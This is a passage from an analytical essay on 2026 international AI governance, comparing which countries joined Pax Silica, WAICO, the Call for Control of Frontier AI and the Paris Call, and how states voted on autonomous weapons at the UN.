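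At the June meeting, the United States and 34 other governments also signed a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, favours "pro-innovation regulation", private investment and wider access to computing power. The signatories "support", "aim", "seek" and "intend", so it would be hard to show that one had broken a commitment. Like the New Delhi declaration, the statement does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

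So far, the funding for Pax Silica is for trade. Tanner and colleagues describe a plan for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that tracks shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will try it first. The system could help a country that exports minerals or handles cargo, but it does little for one that wants engineers to adapt a medical AI model.

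In November, ten Pax Silica partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) places the declaration in the context of competition with China.

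None of the ten partners that joined in June signed it. Perhaps they found the subject too sensitive, or perhaps Washington asked only a core group. Either way, the wider partnership seems easier to join than the part that deals with controls.

The San Francisco text also shows that a group formed to promote AI can be seriously concerned about misuse. At the June meeting Jacob Helberg, who runs the partnership, said that Washington viewed danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security" (The National (2026)). That argument is risk-focused, but its remedy is to let the technology's main supplier control who gets it. Developing countries that complain of gatekeeping mean this combination of risk-focused argument and supplier control.

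Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so either another country had joined or Finland was counted twice.

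The leaders want companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate standards. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

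Seven of the 20 countries are in the Global South by the UN agency's definition: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The text includes aims that would benefit them. The leaders promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI, and they want countries in every region to have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The launch list includes no Latin American country. It also omits the United States and China, the two governments with the most power to carry out the appeal.

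**The Paris Call.** France gathered a smaller group on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). All of these governments except France had already backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyber and biological misuse and to loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

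This text matters mostly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and they can provide access to models that Bahrain or Norway could never build. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by that date, though the text remained open to new signatories.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people harmed by it have a remedy. Governments have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence. The convention is therefore more relevant when a public system wrongly refuses a patient treatment than to loss of control over a frontier model.

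Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, and several Latin American governments helped negotiate it. The first signatories included the United States (under President Biden), Britain, Israel and the EU. A state that signs must also ratify the treaty to become a party, and governments sometimes sign under one leader and lose interest under the next.

### What predicts who joins

Memberships overlap too much for countries to divide neatly into two blocs. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are all in WAICO and signed the Call for Control, and Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and joined WAICO in 2026.

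The ten countries in the next table differ in their framings, allies and industries. The framing column is based on their speeches, strategies and laws, because labelling countries by what they signed would make the test circular.

| Country | Framing | Alliances | Place in the AI supply chain | Joined or signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Capability | Leads its own alliances | Builds frontier models and designs chips | Pax Silica |
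| China | Both | Rival of the United States | Builds frontier models | WAICO |
| India | Capability | Partner of the United States, no formal alliance | Large software industry, wants its own models | Pax Silica |
| Germany | Risk, through EU law | NATO member | Makes parts for chip machinery | Pax Silica, Call for Control |
| Argentina | Capability | Close to Washington under Milei | Mines lithium, buys AI | Pax Silica |
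| Costa Rica | Risk, with a request for common rules | Close to Washington | Mainly buys AI | Pax Silica |
| Kazakhstan | Both | In a military alliance with Russia | Mines critical minerals, buys AI | WAICO, Pax Silica, Call for Control |
| Kenya | Both | Designated a major US ally outside NATO in 2024 | Supplies data workers, buys AI | WAICO, Call for Control |
| Pakistan | Both | Close military partner of China | Mainly buys AI | WAICO |
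| Ethiopia | Capability, in its speeches | BRICS member with close ties to China | Mainly buys AI | WAICO |

Alliance is the best predictor of whether a country joins the Chinese or the American group, and it correctly predicts eight of the ten countries. The exceptions are Kenya, which joined the Chinese group despite its American ties, and Kazakhstan, which joined both.

Framing is a much worse predictor of which initiatives countries join, partly because WAICO and Pax Silica are both capability-focused. WAICO offers training and cooperation between governments, while Pax Silica offers investment and trade. A government that wants more AI could reasonably choose either. Costa Rica and Argentina disagree about regulation, yet both joined Pax Silica, and WAICO members' views on regulation are just as mixed.

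A government's framing is a better guide to whether it signed the Call for Control than its closeness to Washington. Predicting that governments with some focus on risk signed and the others did not gives the right answer for seven of the ten countries in the table and the wrong one for China, Pakistan and Costa Rica. Closeness to Washington is a weaker guide, since two of the six countries close to it (counting the United States itself) signed, as did one of the other four.

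The supply chain explains some of what remains. The United States and China did not sign this appeal for outside checks on frontier models, and neither did India, which hopes to build such models itself. This fits the pattern from nuclear energy and GM crops. The supply chain also helps to explain why Pax Silica would want Kazakhstan and Argentina, but this is nearly true by definition because the group exists to secure minerals and chips. South Africa also has minerals but joined WAICO, which suggests that minerals alone don't decide which group a country joins.

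Ten countries are too few for a proper test, and another author might label Pakistan or China differently. The Call's launch list also depends on whom Finland and Norway managed to ask in time. Two days after the launch, Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, so his government's absence from the list may be weak evidence of its views.

### Why Kazakhstan signed everything

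Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China and has long tried to stay on good terms with several powers. In Shanghai, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office, Caixin Global reports, and argued that AI governance should cover everything from semiconductors to ethics. He also said WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, according to Xinhua. Two months later he signed the Finnish and Norwegian text, which calls for UN members to explore a new institution.

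Kazakhstan could sign all three because none of them yet requires it to give up another. Pax Silica is non-binding, WAICO offers training, and the Call's main duties would fall on developers that Kazakhstan does not have. If Washington offered chips only to partners that kept Chinese equipment out of their data centres, Kazakhstan would have to choose between the two, and its choice would show much more about its alignment than the three signatures do.

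Gulf states have made similar use of the choice. Bahrain signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in June, along with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Bahrain then signed the Call for Control in September and the Paris Call in November, so within five months it had endorsed both pro-growth regulation and mandatory testing. The two are compatible if the tests are quick and cover only frontier models, but a company could still cite the June text to object to a Bahraini test, and an official could cite the later two to defend it.

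### Votes on autonomous weapons

The UN's civilian AI talks exclude weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Governments discuss those weapons separately, and the General Assembly does hold recorded votes on this subject. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does.

In 2023 the committee supported a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly supported it by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. In 2024 the vote was 161 to 3 in the committee, with 13 abstentions, and 166 to 3 in the Assembly, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The committee vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Stop Killer Robots' latest count, from autumn 2026, is 163 in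 favour (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

Among countries that voted in the Assembly, the share in favour went from 91 percent in 2023 to 90 percent in 2024. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* highlights the rise in votes in favour from 152 to 166, but 17 more countries voted in 2024. Small delegations miss votes for many reasons, so a change of ten or so in these totals may not reflect a change in support.

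Who held back is more informative. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the 15 countries that did not support the 2023 resolution in the full Assembly:

- **Against:** Belarus, India, Mali and Russia.
- **Abstaining:** China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Twelve of the 15 are in the Global South by UN Trade and Development's definition, but so were most of the 152 countries in favour, so region predicts very little. Human Rights Watch points out that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye have invested heavily in autonomous weapons or the technology behind them, and Russia has too. Mali and Niger are not major arms developers, but both had military governments that were moving closer to Russia.

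The vote supports the idea that governments resist limits on what they build or hope to build. Türkiye, a large exporter of military drones, abstained in 2023 but signed the Call for Control in 2026. A weapons treaty could restrict Türkiye's own companies, whereas the Call would put the heaviest duties on American and Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates also abstained and later signed, but self-interest explains its signature less well because it wants to develop AI models.

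The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York, and the 2025 one called on negotiators in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement. A government could vote for either and still oppose a ban or any other treaty.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting this rule since discussions began in 2014. The United States is a Western power, Israel is its close ally, Russia is a rival of both, and India is a leading voice of the Global South.

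Many developing countries have pushed the other way. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from a draft text. A year later more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the drafting, so this coalition also crosses regions. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

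The convention's review conference in November fell short of what the campaigners wanted. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres had asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They agreed to keep talking and to develop rules by 2028, but left open whether those rules would be binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States as well.

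Many developing countries are asking for limits on AI in weapons, while some of the strongest military powers are asking for freedom to develop it. A government can want more AI in clinics and less in missiles without contradiction, so a label like "capability-focused" would describe only part of its position.

### What rival bodies do to common rules

When several bodies cover the same subject, governments can choose the one whose procedures suit them. Supporters of a weapons treaty have a large majority in the General Assembly, while opponents do better in Geneva, where a single objection can block a decision. In civilian AI, the United States prefers partnerships it leads, China promotes both the UN and WAICO, and European governments have organised appeals among willing leaders. Each approach produces a text closer to what its sponsor wants than one all three would accept.

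Competition for members also keeps duties light. If WAICO required strict tests of AI systems, a government that disliked them could join Pax Silica and still have international partners. If Pax Silica required its members to refuse Chinese models, it would probably lose some of the countries whose minerals it wants. The sponsors therefore have reason to offer benefits first and ask for little. But the overlaps don't fully explain the weak rules, since the summits produced no binding duties even before WAICO and Pax Silica existed.

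Smaller countries gain some benefit from having more forums to choose from. Kenya can seek training through WAICO, learn test methods through the international network of AI safety institutes and support outside evaluation through the Call. If one sponsor loses interest, Kenya still has the others. It also has more bargaining power because both China and the United States want partners. But a ministry with two people who understand AI policy can't send them to every meeting, and a country that attends without preparing may endorse whatever the host has drafted.

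Separate memberships could do lasting damage if they lead to incompatible technical standards. SESEC asks whether WAICO will be open to different approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. If WAICO's members accepted one set of safety tests and Pax Silica's members another, a company selling a diagnostic system in both markets would have to test it twice, and might skip the smaller one. Kazakhstan would have to decide which results to accept. In Shanghai, Guterres asked for standards on testing, risk identification and liability that countries would recognise across borders, according to Caixin Global. If WAICO and the safety institutes accepted each other's tests, a country could belong to either group without companies having to repeat their tests to sell there.

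### Motives and compliance

It is hard to tell from a signature why a government signed. Kenya's president may have backed the Call because he fears loss of control, wants Kenyan experts to have access to evaluation, or sees Finland and Norway as useful partners. Brazil may have joined WAICO for the training or for its relations with China. Declining to sign is just as ambiguous, since a government may object to the text, dislike its sponsor or have more urgent business.

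Signatures, votes and memberships show even less about what happens afterwards. The Call's signatories asked for mandatory testing, but each would need a law to require it at home, and a new leader could drop the idea. China's ratification of WAICO helps the organisation start work, but it doesn't show whether any clinic in Zambia will benefit. Someone could check a promise of training by counting the people trained and asking what jobs they do two years later. The Paris signatories' promise to put evaluation results in a public repository is easier to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the results appear.
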